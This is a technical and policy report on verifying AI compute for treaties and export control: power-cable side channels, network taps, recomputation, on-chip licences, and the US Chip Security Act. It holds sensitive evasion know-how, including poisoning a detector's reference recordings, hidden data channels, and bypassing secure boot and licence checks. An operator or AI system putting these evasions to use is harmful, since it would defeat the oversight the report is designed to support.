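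Inspectors can avoid relying on the owner's software by clamping a sensor around the chip's power cable. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) tested this on an H200, with 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work and 680 of disguised work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports that Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier was 97% accurate on model families absent from its training data. Its detection rate fell to between 48% and 88% when the operator mixed a light form of training with other work, but a second test that checked for each model update raised the rate to at least 98%.

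Kimpson tried a different approach, in which inspectors record the work that the operator has declared and a detector raises an alarm at anything unlike it. The inspectors therefore don't have to guess how the operator might disguise training. In 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200, the detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second intervals that contained training, including training hidden in five different ways. When it ran continuously, it caught all 188 episodes in which the chip switched between inference and hidden training, typically within 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

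A rate based on one false alarm is very uncertain, but at that rate 10,000 chips would produce over 1,100 false alarms an hour. Chips in a cluster train together, so inspectors could perhaps ignore single alarms and respond only when many chips trigger them at once. Kimpson tested only one chip, running a small model of 168 million parameters, and did not test the detector against an operator who adjusts a disguise until it goes undetected.

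The method also depends on accurate reference recordings of permitted work. If inspectors forget to record one kind of permitted work, repeated alarms usually reveal the mistake quickly. But if the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the detector can learn to treat training as normal. In Kimpson's test, adding 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings used to set the alarm threshold made the detector miss one kind of hidden training completely. It still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training, so inspectors who tested it with an ordinary run would have thought it was working. Inspectors could make the reference recordings on their own chips instead, but those recordings would have to match the behaviour of the operator's chips.

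Clamp-on sensors suit existing sites because they require no change to the chip. But covering a large site would take tens of thousands of sensors unless inspectors monitored a random sample. Detailed readings may also expose secrets. Rahman and Tajdari cite an earlier study in which magnetic readings from a GPU's power cable revealed the structure of the model it was running.

Monfared and colleagues test a chip by giving it tasks instead of monitoring it. In their memory test, the chip stores a 60-gigabyte block of random data. At unpredictable times, the inspector's computer sends a challenge that the chip can answer quickly only if the block is still in its own memory. On an H100, answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the block was in the server's memory. Running a language model with 72 billion parameters needed so much of the chip's memory that part of the block had to be moved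 out, which was detectable from the delay.

The test barely slows other work or increases power use, but it takes up three-quarters of an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory. Monfared and colleagues also tried three kinds of puzzle that take longer to solve when the chip is busy with something else. These puzzles, run on H100s or older T4 chips, used noticeably more power and slowed legitimate work. All four tests show how busy a chip is but not whether it is training, so they would be most useful for chips that the operator has declared idle. Monfared and colleagues have not measured how often the tests would raise false alarms or miss hidden work.

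### Network taps

A network tap copies the data that passes through a cable. At the boundary of a data centre, that data includes instructions to start jobs, users' questions and the model's answers. Inside the data centre, taps on the storage network could show which training data and models the chips load, and taps on the links between chips could capture samples of the calculation.

To protect these secrets, the tap would send inspectors only hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and changing even one character of the data produces a different hash. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from the hash to the data. The operator would keep the original data and have to produce it if inspectors asked. If what the operator produced didn't match the hash, the original data would have been lost or altered. A matching hash doesn't show that the computation was permitted, so inspectors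 would still have to examine the data under controlled conditions.

*The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (2026), a research note by Cankaya, estimates the cost for a site with 200,000 GPUs. It starts with a group of 256 chips that generates 385,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. In a common format, each token takes about 250 bytes to send, which gives:

385,000 × 250 bytes × 8 bits ≈ 0.77 gigabits per second

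Nearly 800 such groups would send about 600 gigabits per second. According to the note, 300 optical transceivers and 150 simple processing chips could handle a hundred times as much, which leaves room for heavy traffic of other kinds. The transceivers would cost $450 each and the chips $5,000 each, for a total of $885,000. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Colossus 1, a site built from the same equipment, cost $9.3 billion, so the taps would add about 0.01% to the cost.

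This figure covers only materials. Inspectors would also have to install the taps, guard them and make sure no other cable left the building. But even if these tasks cost a hundred times as much as the materials, the total would be below 1% of the cost of the site. The estimate is more sensitive to the volume of traffic, and according to Cankaya, what enters and leaves an AI data centre is an open research question.

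Tapping the network inside the site is much harder. The links from one group of 256 chips to the others can carry about 205 terabits per second, more than 250,000 times the traffic that the note expects the group to exchange with the outside world. Nobody could store it all. The note proposes putting an optical splitter on every link and connecting one link at a time, chosen at random, to a device that records about 0.01% of the traffic. The operator could not predict which link would be next. For a $9.3 billion site, the estimated costs are:

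| Where inspectors place the taps | Share of the site's cost | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Site boundary | about 0.01% | $0.9 million |
| Storage network | 0.3–0.5% | $28–47 million |
| Optical links between chips | 0.2–1.5% | $19–140 million |

A splitter diverts some of the light in a cable, and many links have little light to spare, so some sites would have to replace their transceivers first. Splitters also do not work on copper cables, which connect the 72 chips in a GB200 rack. Copying that traffic would require modified parts from the manufacturer and at least a year of preparation. One such rack has about as much computing power as 180 H100s, and after three years of better algorithms, 220 H100s might be enough to train a model that matches GPT-4. Google's TPUs are another problem, because more than 9,000 of them can train a model together without sending data through the outermost network.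 The storage and boundary taps might still reveal the model as it entered or left.

The basic equipment has been on sale for years. Cankaya notes that the German stock exchange uses 60 devices to capture and timestamp trading data. But the exchange runs its own network, whereas a data centre's owner could help its government deceive the taps. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* recommends a small pilot at a site that only serves models, which would test both the equipment and the cost estimates.

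### Protected computing environments

A protected computing environment is a sealed-off part of a processor that encrypts the data it processes, so even the machine's owner should not be able to read or change that data. Attestation can cover the code loaded there as well as the firmware, so an inspector can confirm that the chip has loaded an approved program. If attestation also covers the model, the inspector can check that the model is on the approved list without seeing the model or its users' questions.

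This method exposes fewer secrets than reading logs, but someone must first examine the program to approve it. It covers only the chips that take part, so an inspector could receive valid proofs from 9,000 chips and know nothing about the other 1,000. The proofs also don't show what an approved general-purpose program is doing with the data it receives.

In *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne proposes extending protected environments to an entire data centre and adding tamper-evident cameras and access controls. An operator could then prove, for example, that a model had certain safeguards or reasoned in readable text. Aarne says the existing technologies are a patchwork and need more development and precise standards before a law or treaty can require them.

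Companies can already buy protected environments for individual machines, but many existing chips do not fully support them. Google's, Amazon's and AMD's AI chips do not encrypt the links between chips. On Nvidia's Hopper generation, data must pass through an encrypted area of the server's memory, which slows transfers. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* predicts that efficient encryption across whole clusters will not be possible before Nvidia's Rubin generation, which follows Blackwell.

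Protected environments also have a discouraging security record. Monfared and colleagues list repeated successful attacks on Intel's and AMD's, and a recent low-cost attack on Nvidia's. Nvidia says its design does not aim to stop advanced physical attacks. That may be acceptable for a bank renting a server from a reputable cloud company, but not for checking a government that could attempt such attacks in its own laboratories. The other side would also have to trust the company that made the chips and issued their keys.

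Protected environments can even prevent inspectors from reading the traffic that network taps record. Normally an operator can keep the encryption keys and decrypt the recorded traffic for inspectors later. In a protected environment, the chip hides its keys from the operator, so the operator might be unable to decrypt the traffic even if it wanted to.

### Rerunning a sample of the work

In recomputation, the operator commits to a record of everything its chips did, and trusted machines rerun a random sample of the work to see whether they get the same results. In MIRI's design, Cankaya combines recomputation with network taps for use between rival states that do not trust each other's equipment. The design is a working draft, and Cankaya invites experts to find mistakes in it.

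Taps at the boundary of each group of chips send hashes of all traffic to both the operator and the inspectors. The operator stores the original data and lists what they are, for example a customer's question and the model's answer. Later, the inspectors choose hashes at random and send their choices through a one-way link to a guarded room inside the data centre. The operator supplies the matching data, the model and the software settings.

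Machines in the room check the data against the hashes, rerun the computation and compare the result with the record. Other software then checks whether the model was on the approved list and whether its output broke any rules. Only a short verdict leaves the room. If the operator cannot produce data that match a hash, it fails the check outright. If the rerun gives a different answer, the inspectors investigate, because the operator may have lied or there may have been a technical fault.

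The sample can be tiny. Cankaya's example is a site with 200,000 GPUs that handles about 17 billion requests a day. Suppose that 0.1% of the records, or 17 million, are false. As with random checks on chips, the chance that 3,000 reruns catch at least one false record is:

1 − 0.999<sup>3,000</sup> ≈ 95%

The inspectors would rerun about one request in 5.7 million. With 1,000 reruns, they would have a 63% chance of catching a hidden project that accounted for 0.1% of the records. If all records represent the same amount of work, 200 of the site's GPUs could do that much. A hidden project that used 5,000 GPUs would occupy 2.5% of the site, and 119 reruns would give a 95% chance of catching it.

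An operator could hide a lot of work in a few large records, so inspectors would have to choose records with probability proportional to the computing time they represent. The example also assumes that a rerun always exposes a false record. If it did so only half the time, inspectors would need about twice as many reruns.

No sample can include work that the operator never recorded. Cankaya's design addresses this by requiring the operator to explain all traffic that leaves the chips. Inspectors could also estimate how much computing the declared jobs should have taken and compare that with the chips' capacity. Another option is to fill the chips' memory with random data, leaving no room for a hidden model, and then ask for parts of the data to check that it is still there. Cankaya estimates that this would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of chips and hours for its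 storage drives. The company Amodo Design has begun experimenting with wiping memory in this way.

Inference is easier to check than training. A few hundred chips can handle a customer's request by themselves, so taps around the group capture everything going in and out. A large training run involves many groups that constantly exchange data. Inspectors would have to treat the whole cluster as one unit or tap the very fast links inside it.

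### Why an honest rerun can give a different answer

Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, a machine that keeps only three digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 changes nothing. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. AI chips do billions of such sums, and the order can depend on the type of chip, the software and how many requests the chip is handling at once.

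Cankaya believes that operators can solve this by recording the conditions that affect rounding. Most of these conditions rarely change. The number of requests in each batch changes constantly, but it is easy to log because it is a single number. As a proof of concept, Cankaya built software that reproduces a chip's exact rounding for a model with 4 billion parameters. The software is not yet efficient, and inspectors would need versions for many combinations of chips and software.

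The alternative is to accept small differences and use statistics to judge whether the claimed model could have produced the answer. This is easier to add to existing systems, but an operator could use the permitted differences to hide information.

### Hidden channels

An operator who wants to run secret work needs to get instructions to the chips and results back. The operator might hide these in the timing of messages, in unused parts of the message format, or in small choices of wording. Radio signals and power lines could bypass the taps. Inspectors can reduce these channels by delaying and reformatting traffic, adding electrical filters and broadcasting noise, but they probably can't eliminate them. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* roughly estimates that 100 bits per second might still get past the boundary taps, and calls for tests against real traffic.

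At 100 bits per second, sending out a model with 100 billion 16-bit parameters would take about 500 years. A channel that narrow would stop an operator from removing a secretly trained model, unless someone carried it past the guards on a drive. But it could still carry about two words of plain text per second, so it might not stop the operator from putting questions to the model inside the data centre.

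The inspected state worries instead about leaks to the inspectors, because their machines would handle its models and its customers' data. Cankaya thinks that leaking even a few bits could matter, so the guarded room needs much stricter protection than the rest of the site. The room might contain as few as three racks of equipment, which would make that protection more practical. The section on inspections covers the further problems that military sites raise.

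### Machines that both sides can accept

Neither government would trust the result of a check run on a machine that the other had built. Harack and colleagues describe one scheme that would use simple verification devices in ordinary data centres, along with a separate data centre that both sides had checked, where they could run confidential computations.

Cankaya doubts that rival states can ever verify a complex chip well enough. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the chemistry of its silicon, without adding any circuits. Such a change is nearly impossible to detect, even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and according to Cankaya they succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

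The MIRI design instead puts at least three sets of machines in the room: one that the operator trusts, one that the inspectors trust and one from a third party. All receive the same data, and no result leaves unless they agree. Each side has to trust only its own set. Both sides would inspect the glass fibres that copy and direct the data, which are far simpler than chips. The trusted machines could pass the heavy calculations to ordinary GPUs without revealing the answer in the operator's record, so a GPU that had been tampered with would not have the answer it needed to fake.

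This arrangement has its own weaknesses. The machines could share a flaw, especially if they used similar software. One side could also make its machine disagree on purpose, which would block a result and could leak information one bit at a time. The two governments would have to agree in advance how many faults to tolerate and how to investigate them. Otherwise, a government that cheated could blame every mismatch on a malfunction, or an ordinary malfunction could end the treaty.

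Cankaya aims for a system that costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and that engineers can install within weeks or months. Taps and a few racks of computers might meet the cost target. The schedule looks optimistic because key parts, such as a tamper-resistant device for removing hidden messages from traffic, do not exist yet. Harack and colleagues assume five years of serious effort, which seems more realistic for a system meant to withstand a major power.

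Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the guarded room. They let the operator prove mathematically that a particular model produced a particular output without revealing the model's parameters, and the verifier does not need to trust the machine that made the proof. The proofs take a lot of computing. One system needed 803 seconds on an A100 to prove a single forward pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens.

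Checking only a sample of requests reduces the computing required. Cankaya calculates that 100 GPUs, or 0.05% of a 200,000-GPU site, could produce about 11,000 such proofs a day. If all of them succeeded, inspectors could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the day's requests were false. For a model a hundred times larger, Cankaya expects each proof to need about ten times as much computing. But current proof systems work with whole numbers and do not reproduce how AI chips round numbers, and most reveal the model's architecture.

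## Building controls into new chips

Several of the checks described so far fail if the owner alters the server's software, extracts a chip's private key or disconnects the chip. Hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are monitoring or control functions built into the chip or the equipment around it, are meant to make such evasion harder. Some need only new firmware, which may be enough for locating chips by signal timing, but the stronger ones need a new chip design.

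### What today's chips already do

According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), the H100 already has many of the necessary parts. Besides the private key and attestation that location checks rely on, it has secure boot, which checks the firmware's signature whenever the chip starts. It also has counters for the operations it performs, the data it exchanges with other chips and the power it draws.

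Nvidia designed the security features for cloud customers who share machines, and the counters to help engineers find faults. Neither is meant to withstand an owner with a laboratory. The counters are accessible through the firmware, so someone who altered the firmware might falsify the totals. To control an unwilling owner, designers would have to add secure usage meters, packaging that reveals tampering, limits on how many chips can work together, or licences that a chip needs to keep working.

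### Packaging and fingerprints

Petrie and colleagues propose sealing the AI chip in an enclosure with a small "guarantee processor". All the chip's instructions and data would pass through this processor, which could record or restrict what the chip does. If sensors detected someone opening the enclosure, the processor would erase its secret keys, and it could also blow microscopic fuses to disable the chip permanently. Without those keys, the chip would fail its next location check or inspection.

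Ansari argues that such protection need not be perfect. A company trying to avoid fees or reports would mostly attack the software, which properly enforced secure boot can address. A well-funded smuggler could buy equipment that infers keys from a chip's power use or disrupts a licence check by briefly changing the voltage. A government laboratory could rewire the circuits with an ion beam, but doing this to thousands of chips would be implausibly expensive. Against governments, Ansari therefore aims for tamper evidence, meaning that an attack leaves traces inspectors can find later.

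The cost argument applies only to attacks that someone must repeat on every chip. A laboratory that dissects one chip might find a design flaw that it could exploit in all the others through software. A state could also plant a weakness at the factory, which Ansari considers a more serious threat than rewiring. Traces of tampering also don't help if inspectors never see the chip again.

Designers can also build in fingerprinting, which identifies a chip by small physical differences instead of a stored key. One option is a physical unclonable function, a circuit that turns those differences into a response that no other chip should be able to reproduce. For example, the circuit may compare how fast signals travel along two paths designed to be identical. Ansari lists these circuits as a possible basis for a chip register, but cites a warning that their security and feasibility need more research.

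Tee and Happel's fingerprinting method works without a control circuit built into the chip, so it could help with existing chips if inspectors had recorded each chip's fingerprint before anyone could swap the chip. A fingerprint identifies a chip but does not stop a smuggler from using it.

### Meters and limits on linked chips

A secure meter would let inspectors check how much work a chip has done without trusting the owner's software. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) describes a meter in a protected part of the chip that counts clock cycles, or a similar measure of activity, and signs the total. Inspectors could compare the totals from all the chips with the jobs the operator declared.

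Petrie has also proposed dividing the meter into as many as 10,000 small security blocks across the chip. Each would control a piece of circuitry that the chip needs, and would have a usage allowance that falls as the chip works. At 40,000 transistors per block, the blocks would take up little of an H100, which has 80 billion:

10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the chip

Because there are so many blocks, an attacker cannot free the chip from its controls by defeating just one. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors would leave enough room for protection against voltage changes and power measurements. A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure is easier to protect, but it is a single point of failure. Nobody has published how much the processor would slow the chip. According to Ansari, nobody had built either design or tested it against physical attack as of April 2026.

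Limits on linking chips would prevent owners from combining them into a cluster large enough for a forbidden training run. O'Gara and colleagues describe two versions. In the first, a fixed set, chips exchange data at high speed only with other members of a group chosen in advance. In the second, an adjustable cap, each chip checks the identities of its partners and connects to no more than a certain number, which a regulator can change. Chips could enforce either limit by encrypting everything they send and sharing keys only with permitted partners. The H100 can already encrypt data sent to and from the server's main processor, but would probably need more encryption hardware for its fast links to other GPUs.

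A fixed set of chips is hard to repair, because a replacement for a broken chip does not belong to the set. A greater weakness, O'Gara and colleagues warn, is that a few compromised chips could carry averaged gradients between sets that are supposed to be separate. If 100,000 chips were divided into 100 sets, one compromised chip in each might be enough. A government laboratory might be able to alter a hundred chips even if it could not alter thousands.

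Training methods that exchange less data weaken these limits further. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections. O'Gara and colleagues note that licences are less vulnerable to these methods because they act on each chip, however its owner connects it.

### How an operating licence would work

In the United States, the current proposal for operating licences comes from Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois. In 2025 he planned a bill to stop unlicensed chips from starting, Reuters reported. The Chip Security Act, which he co-sponsors, is weaker because it would not let anyone switch off a diverted chip. In November 2026 Foster announced that he would propose a stricter law in 2027, requiring each advanced chip to verify its operating licence before connecting, according to Infobae. His party takes control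 of Congress in January 2027, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026).

The new bill may differ from the scheme Foster (2025) outlined in the talk *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*. Under that scheme, a licence might last six months. Each time the chip started, it would compare the licence's expiry date with a trusted timer, a clock that the owner should not be able to reset. Foster says Nvidia's GPU modules already contain such a timer.

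Licence renewal could follow Petrie's design. The issuer has a private signing key, and every chip contains the matching public key. The chip generates a fresh random number, which the owner sends to the issuer. Before signing a new licence, the issuer could consult the chip register, ask for proof of location and require a report on the chip's use. The licence would contain this random number, so the chip would reject an old licence or one meant for another chip. A licence is a short file, so staff could carry it into a site without an internet connection.

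The scheme depends on compulsory secure boot, because without it the owner could load firmware that skips the licence check. Foster says Nvidia's public documents refer to a debug mode that appears to bypass secure boot. Chips for export could not be allowed to have this mode. The chip would also have to reject older firmware with known flaws and repeat the licence check while running, since an owner might otherwise avoid the check by never restarting the chip. According to ActuIA's *Foster Bill*, Foster acknowledges that blocking chips remotely will be technically challenging.

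Foster's chip would not start if its licence had lapsed. RAND, an American research organisation, described a milder version in which the chip slows to 1% of its normal performance, so 100,000 unlicensed H100s would be only as fast as 1,000 licensed ones. This resembles Intel On Demand, a commercial product that unlocks processor features for customers who pay.

A smuggler who diverted chips just after a renewal could still use them for almost six months. In 180 days, 10,000 H100s could perform about 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations at 40% of their 16-bit speed, three times the estimate for training GPT-4. O'Gara and colleagues instead describe licences that expire after a certain amount of computation. At the same speed, an H100 would use up a licence for 10<sup>21</sup> operations in about a month. Smaller licences limit how much computation a smuggler can do but leave honest owners less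 time to fix a problem with a renewal.

### Stolen keys and mistaken shutdowns

A thief with the issuer's signing key could make valid licences for any number of smuggled chips. In Petrie's design, the public key is part of the chip's permanent circuitry, so an owner cannot substitute another, but the issuer could not replace it after a theft either. Chips made with that key would accept forged licences for as long as they worked. Storing the public key in firmware would make it replaceable, but the thief's best target would then be the chip maker's firmware-signing key, which the thief could use to sign firmware that ignored licences or disabled chips.

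Foster would split the licence key among six countries whose companies control essential steps in chipmaking, and any four of them could issue a licence. A thief would have to steal four shares, and the system would still work if it lost one country, for example if China invaded Taiwan. However, any three countries could together block all renewals.

If the issuer mistakenly refused to renew the licences of 100,000 H100s and they shut down for a day, the lost computing would cost $4.8 million at $2 per chip-hour, besides the harm to anyone who relied on the services they ran. If renewals were spread evenly over 180 days, a one-day failure at the issuer would stop only about 560 of those chips, and none if owners had to renew a week early. A grace period would also help, but smugglers would benefit from it too.

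Licences would give hackers and hostile governments a new point of attack. A flaw in the licence circuits might let them disable chips in many countries at once, and the maker could not repair permanent circuitry with an update. However, a licence scheme of Foster's kind needs no remote shutdown command, so an attacker who took over the issuer's servers could delay renewals but could not instantly stop chips whose licences were still valid. Nvidia's ability to sign firmware is already an attractive target. Petrie and colleagues recommend open-source designs for the guarantee processor so that outsiders can examine them for flaws and hidden functions.

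Some of the hardware would also benefit owners, because encrypted links between chips make it harder to steal a model. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that reliable controls could let the United States keep selling chips to countries where it might otherwise restrict sales.

These replies are more convincing about accidents and hackers than about misuse by the issuer. A government that can refuse renewals can shut chips down, with a delay of up to six months. Ansari considers this concentration of power the main obstacle to remote disablement, and points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites but cannot switch them off. Foreign buyers may well distrust remote disablement however securely engineers build it.

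Sharing the key does not fully solve this for a treaty between the United States and China. If both had to sign each licence, either could shut down the other's chips by refusing to sign. If one signature were enough, each could license its own chips, and the scheme would not restrain either country. Petrie and colleagues propose requiring approval from all or a majority of a group of governments, so the outcome would depend on which governments belonged to the group.

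### Twenty mechanisms and their readiness

Ansari's taxonomy covers 20 mechanisms: seven for monitoring, six for verifying claims and seven for enforcing rules. Some have more than one rating because a simple version is much closer to use than a secure one.

| Rating | Meaning | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or products exist | Cloud records; recognising training when the operator cooperates; power monitoring; trade-data analysis; physical inspection; refusing cloud access; export controls; reporting of large training runs |
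| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Recognising disguised training; customer identity checks; location by signal timing; chip registers; attestation with existing protected environments; external limits on cluster size; controls on chipmaking equipment |
| Requires research and development | Plausible, but without a working prototype | On-chip meters; attestation of workloads; cryptographic proof of training; guarantee processors; attestation that resists governments; off-switches; remote disablement; licences enforced by the chip |
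| Speculative | No clear way to build it or get it accepted | Joint approval of training runs by several parties; linking limits built into chips; political acceptance of remote disablement |

The entries in the first row require no changes to the chip. The functions that would do most to verify a treaty, such as on-chip meters and off-switches, are mainly in the third row. Ansari advises governments to fund the development of these functions before passing laws that depend on them.

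The ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, so they may miss secret government or company projects that are further ahead. Some ratings may also be too generous. Ansari found no systematic tests of whether operators could disguise training, but rated a method that works despite such disguises as near-term. Rahman and Tajdari's poor result on their hardest disguise suggests that engineering alone may not solve the problem.

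O'Gara and colleagues also conclude that stronger protection against tampering, possibly by governments, is essential. They are more optimistic about limits on linking chips, because chip makers may add the necessary encryption anyway to protect customers' models. The hardware therefore seems less speculative than Ansari's rating implies, although a few compromised chips could still link separate groups.

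### How long replacement would take

Ansari uses an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, then four more years to deploy them widely enough. If work began at the start of 2027, it would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari expects the opportunity to close between about 2032 and 2036, as chipmaking spreads to more countries and training relies less on concentrated clusters.

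How quickly new chips outweigh old ones depends mostly on growth. Suppose development and the start of production take three years, so that every AI chip sold from the start of 2030 has the new controls. Assume also that the world's total computing power grows by 50% a year and that owners retire 10% of the old computing power each year. The old chips' share after *t* years is then:

(0.9 ÷ 1.5)<sup>*t*</sup> = 0.6<sup>*t*</sup>

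New chips would provide more than half of the total after about 16 months, in the spring of 2031. The table compares this result with those for faster growth and no growth, at the same retirement rate.

| Growth of total computing power | Old share after one year | After two years | After four years | Time until new chips provide half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold a year | 36% | 13% | 2% | 8 months |
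| 50% a year | 60% | 36% | 13% | 16 months |
| None | 90% | 81% | 66% | 6 years 7 months |

As with a new register, growth reduces the old chips' share without removing any of them. In all three cases, 66% of the original computing power is still in use after four years. If the stock of 16 million H100-equivalents in late 2025 also grew by 50% a year until 2030, about 53 million without controls would still be in use at the start of 2034, more than three times the 2025 total.

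A government planning to cheat could keep far more than 66% of its old chips. Companies usually retire chips because newer ones are cheaper to run, not because the old ones have failed. At the 0.45% annual replacement rate that Avellar and Grunewald cite, 98% of chips would still be working after four years. Buyers who knew when the controls would be introduced could also stock up beforehand on chips without them.

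## Laws on tracking chips after sale

Old chips will keep working for years without any new controls, so a regulator who wants to know where they are needs legal power over the people who hold them. American export law provides some of that power, because it still applies to products that have left the country and changed hands. The Chip Security Act, which Congress seemed close to passing in early December 2026, would require the US Commerce Department to use that power.

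### How export law follows a product

A country's laws ordinarily apply to its own territory, citizens and companies. The United States goes further by attaching its export rules to the product. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department, mainly through BIS, control exports from the United States, re-exports between foreign countries, and in-country transfers, which are changes of use or user within a foreign country. A Malaysian company that sends restricted servers to China is re-exporting them, so it may need an American licence even if no American takes part in the sale.

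US export rules apply to Nvidia's chips even though TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. Under the foreign direct product rule, they can cover an item made abroad if certain American technology, software or factory equipment was used to make it. A separate rule covers foreign products if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of their value, usually 25%.

A licence permits a particular transaction, and BIS can attach conditions to the licence. For example, BIS might require the exporter to confirm delivery, keep the chips at one address or ask permission before the buyer resells them. Breaking a condition is a violation even if the chips never reach a forbidden country.

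BIS cannot attach conditions to a sale that needs no licence. In the mid-2020s, sales to countries such as Malaysia often needed none if neither the buyer nor its parent company came from a restricted country. Even then, general rules barred a seller from going ahead if it knew, or had strong reason to suspect, that the chips were going on to a forbidden user, and required it to keep records of the sale for five years.

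BIS carries out end-use checks to verify what buyers say. An officer may visit the buyer before BIS grants a licence or after the goods arrive. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case were allegedly meant to deceive inspectors during this kind of check.

### What BIS can do without a new statute

BIS could already impose much of what the Chip Security Act would require. It can make location verification a condition of a licence, extend the licence requirement to more countries by regulation, or notify a company that a particular sale needs a licence. The 2018 law also lets it demand records and issue subpoenas. BIS needed no new statute for its November 2026 rule on remote access, for example. The Act would therefore mainly require BIS to use powers it already has, which matters if an administration prefers to sell more chips and leave those powers unused.

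BIS is short of staff and money for this work. CNAS reported an enforcement budget of $55 million a year, which had to cover every kind of controlled product. That would buy fewer than 2,000 chips at the prices Chinese universities paid. For much of the 2020s, a single export control officer in Singapore covered South-East Asia. An officer who visited two sites a week would see about 100 a year.

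BIS officers have no police powers abroad and need the host government's permission to inspect. China allows checks only through its commerce ministry. In October 2022 BIS adopted a policy to discourage obstruction. If a foreign government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS can put the buyer on its Unverified List, which makes trade with it harder. After another 60 days, BIS can move the buyer to the Entity List. Sellers then need a licence to supply it with most or all American goods, and applications are usually refused.

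The threat of losing access to American goods works on a company that needs more of them, but much less on a shell company that already has its chips. Nvidia has the same problem with its own customers. It stopped selling to Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, after it could not get access for some inspections of shipments, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Stopping sales does not locate the roughly 50,000 GPUs missing from Nvidia's count.

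### What the Chip Security Act would require

Members of Congress introduced the Act in May 2025 and have since weakened its central requirement. A version that the House Rules Committee (2025) published that August would have required every covered chip to have a mechanism "that permits location verification". The most recent public text is Republican congressman Bill Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), dated 28 June. It would instead require a mechanism for reliably verifying whether the chip has been illegally diverted, and regular audits could be enough.

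**Covered chips.** The amendment uses the categories of existing export rules, chiefly 3A090 for advanced chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. Since 2023, the main threshold for 3A090 has been 4,800 TPP, less than a third of an H100's 15,800. The Act would apply only to products designed or marketed for data centres. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card exceeds the threshold, with a TPP of about 5,300, but would be exempt even when used in a data centre. General-purpose processors and network switches would also be exempt.

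The requirement would apply when a chip leaves the United States and whenever someone re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country, but not while it is inside the United States. A smuggler could therefore buy untracked chips there and send them abroad with false papers, as Alan Hao Hsu's network did from Texas. Nvidia could close much of this gap by putting the same firmware on every chip it sells.

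**Accepted methods.** The Commerce Secretary could choose among four kinds of mechanism:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site;
- periodic statements from a company that it can account for all its chips;
- ping-based location verification (PLV), using a trusted landmark server;
- any other method, or combination, that can show with "significant confidence" that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination.

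The second option would suit Amazon or Microsoft, which run their own data centres abroad. The company making the statement would have to be American, a subsidiary of an American company or one that the Secretary considers reliable. An American company would also have to certify that it continuously controls the chips, including their repair and disposal. The Secretary could set different requirements for different regions and companies, such as PLV in Malaysia and yearly audits in Britain.

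In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal experience, objects that "periodic" inspections could be predictable, so an owner could move chips before the inspectors arrived. This criticism of the wording is sound, and the June text keeps that wording. But the text does not prevent the Secretary from choosing random dates, so the seriousness of the problem would depend on the regulations.

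Rehman also considers the bill's deadlines far too long. The dates below are the latest the bill allows, assuming the President signs it on 31 December 2026.

| Time after signing | Commerce Department's task | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Same day | Start assessing possible methods and their costs | 31 December 2026 |
| 210 days | Recommend methods to Congress | 29 July 2027 |
| 270 days | Publish proposed regulations | 27 September 2027 |
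| 1 year | Issue the final rule and apply the requirement | 31 December 2027 |
| 2 years, then yearly for three more | Assess whether stronger methods are needed | End of 2028 to end of 2031 |
| Up to 2 years after an assessment | Require stronger methods, if the Secretary chooses | End of 2030 for the first assessment |

At this pace, the department would have about three months to consider comments on its proposal before issuing the final rule. The first requirement could use only techniques that were feasible on the day the Act became law. Later assessments would have to estimate what it would cost smugglers to defeat each method at scale, an estimate that current studies of PLV mostly lack.

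The Secretary could keep a list of covered chips with each one's location and current user, in effect a register of exported chips. Anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or distributing the chips would have to supply information for the list on request. The Secretary could also verify the owner and location of a chip that "has been exported". On an ordinary reading, this includes chips sold before the Act, although owners would not have to add a security mechanism to those chips unless they moved or resold them.

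Under the June text, the final rule "may include" a duty to tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, so the Secretary could leave the duty out. If it is included, the rule would have to allow reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism first. The duty could also cover evidence of tampering. Supporters have described the obligation more strongly. According to a congressional press release relayed in Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, the bill would compel chip manufacturers to share credible information about diversion.

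If the Secretary did include it, a company would have to report a chip that sent no signal for too long, even without evidence that the chip had left the country. This would catch more smuggling than a duty to report only known diversion, but would also produce more false alarms.

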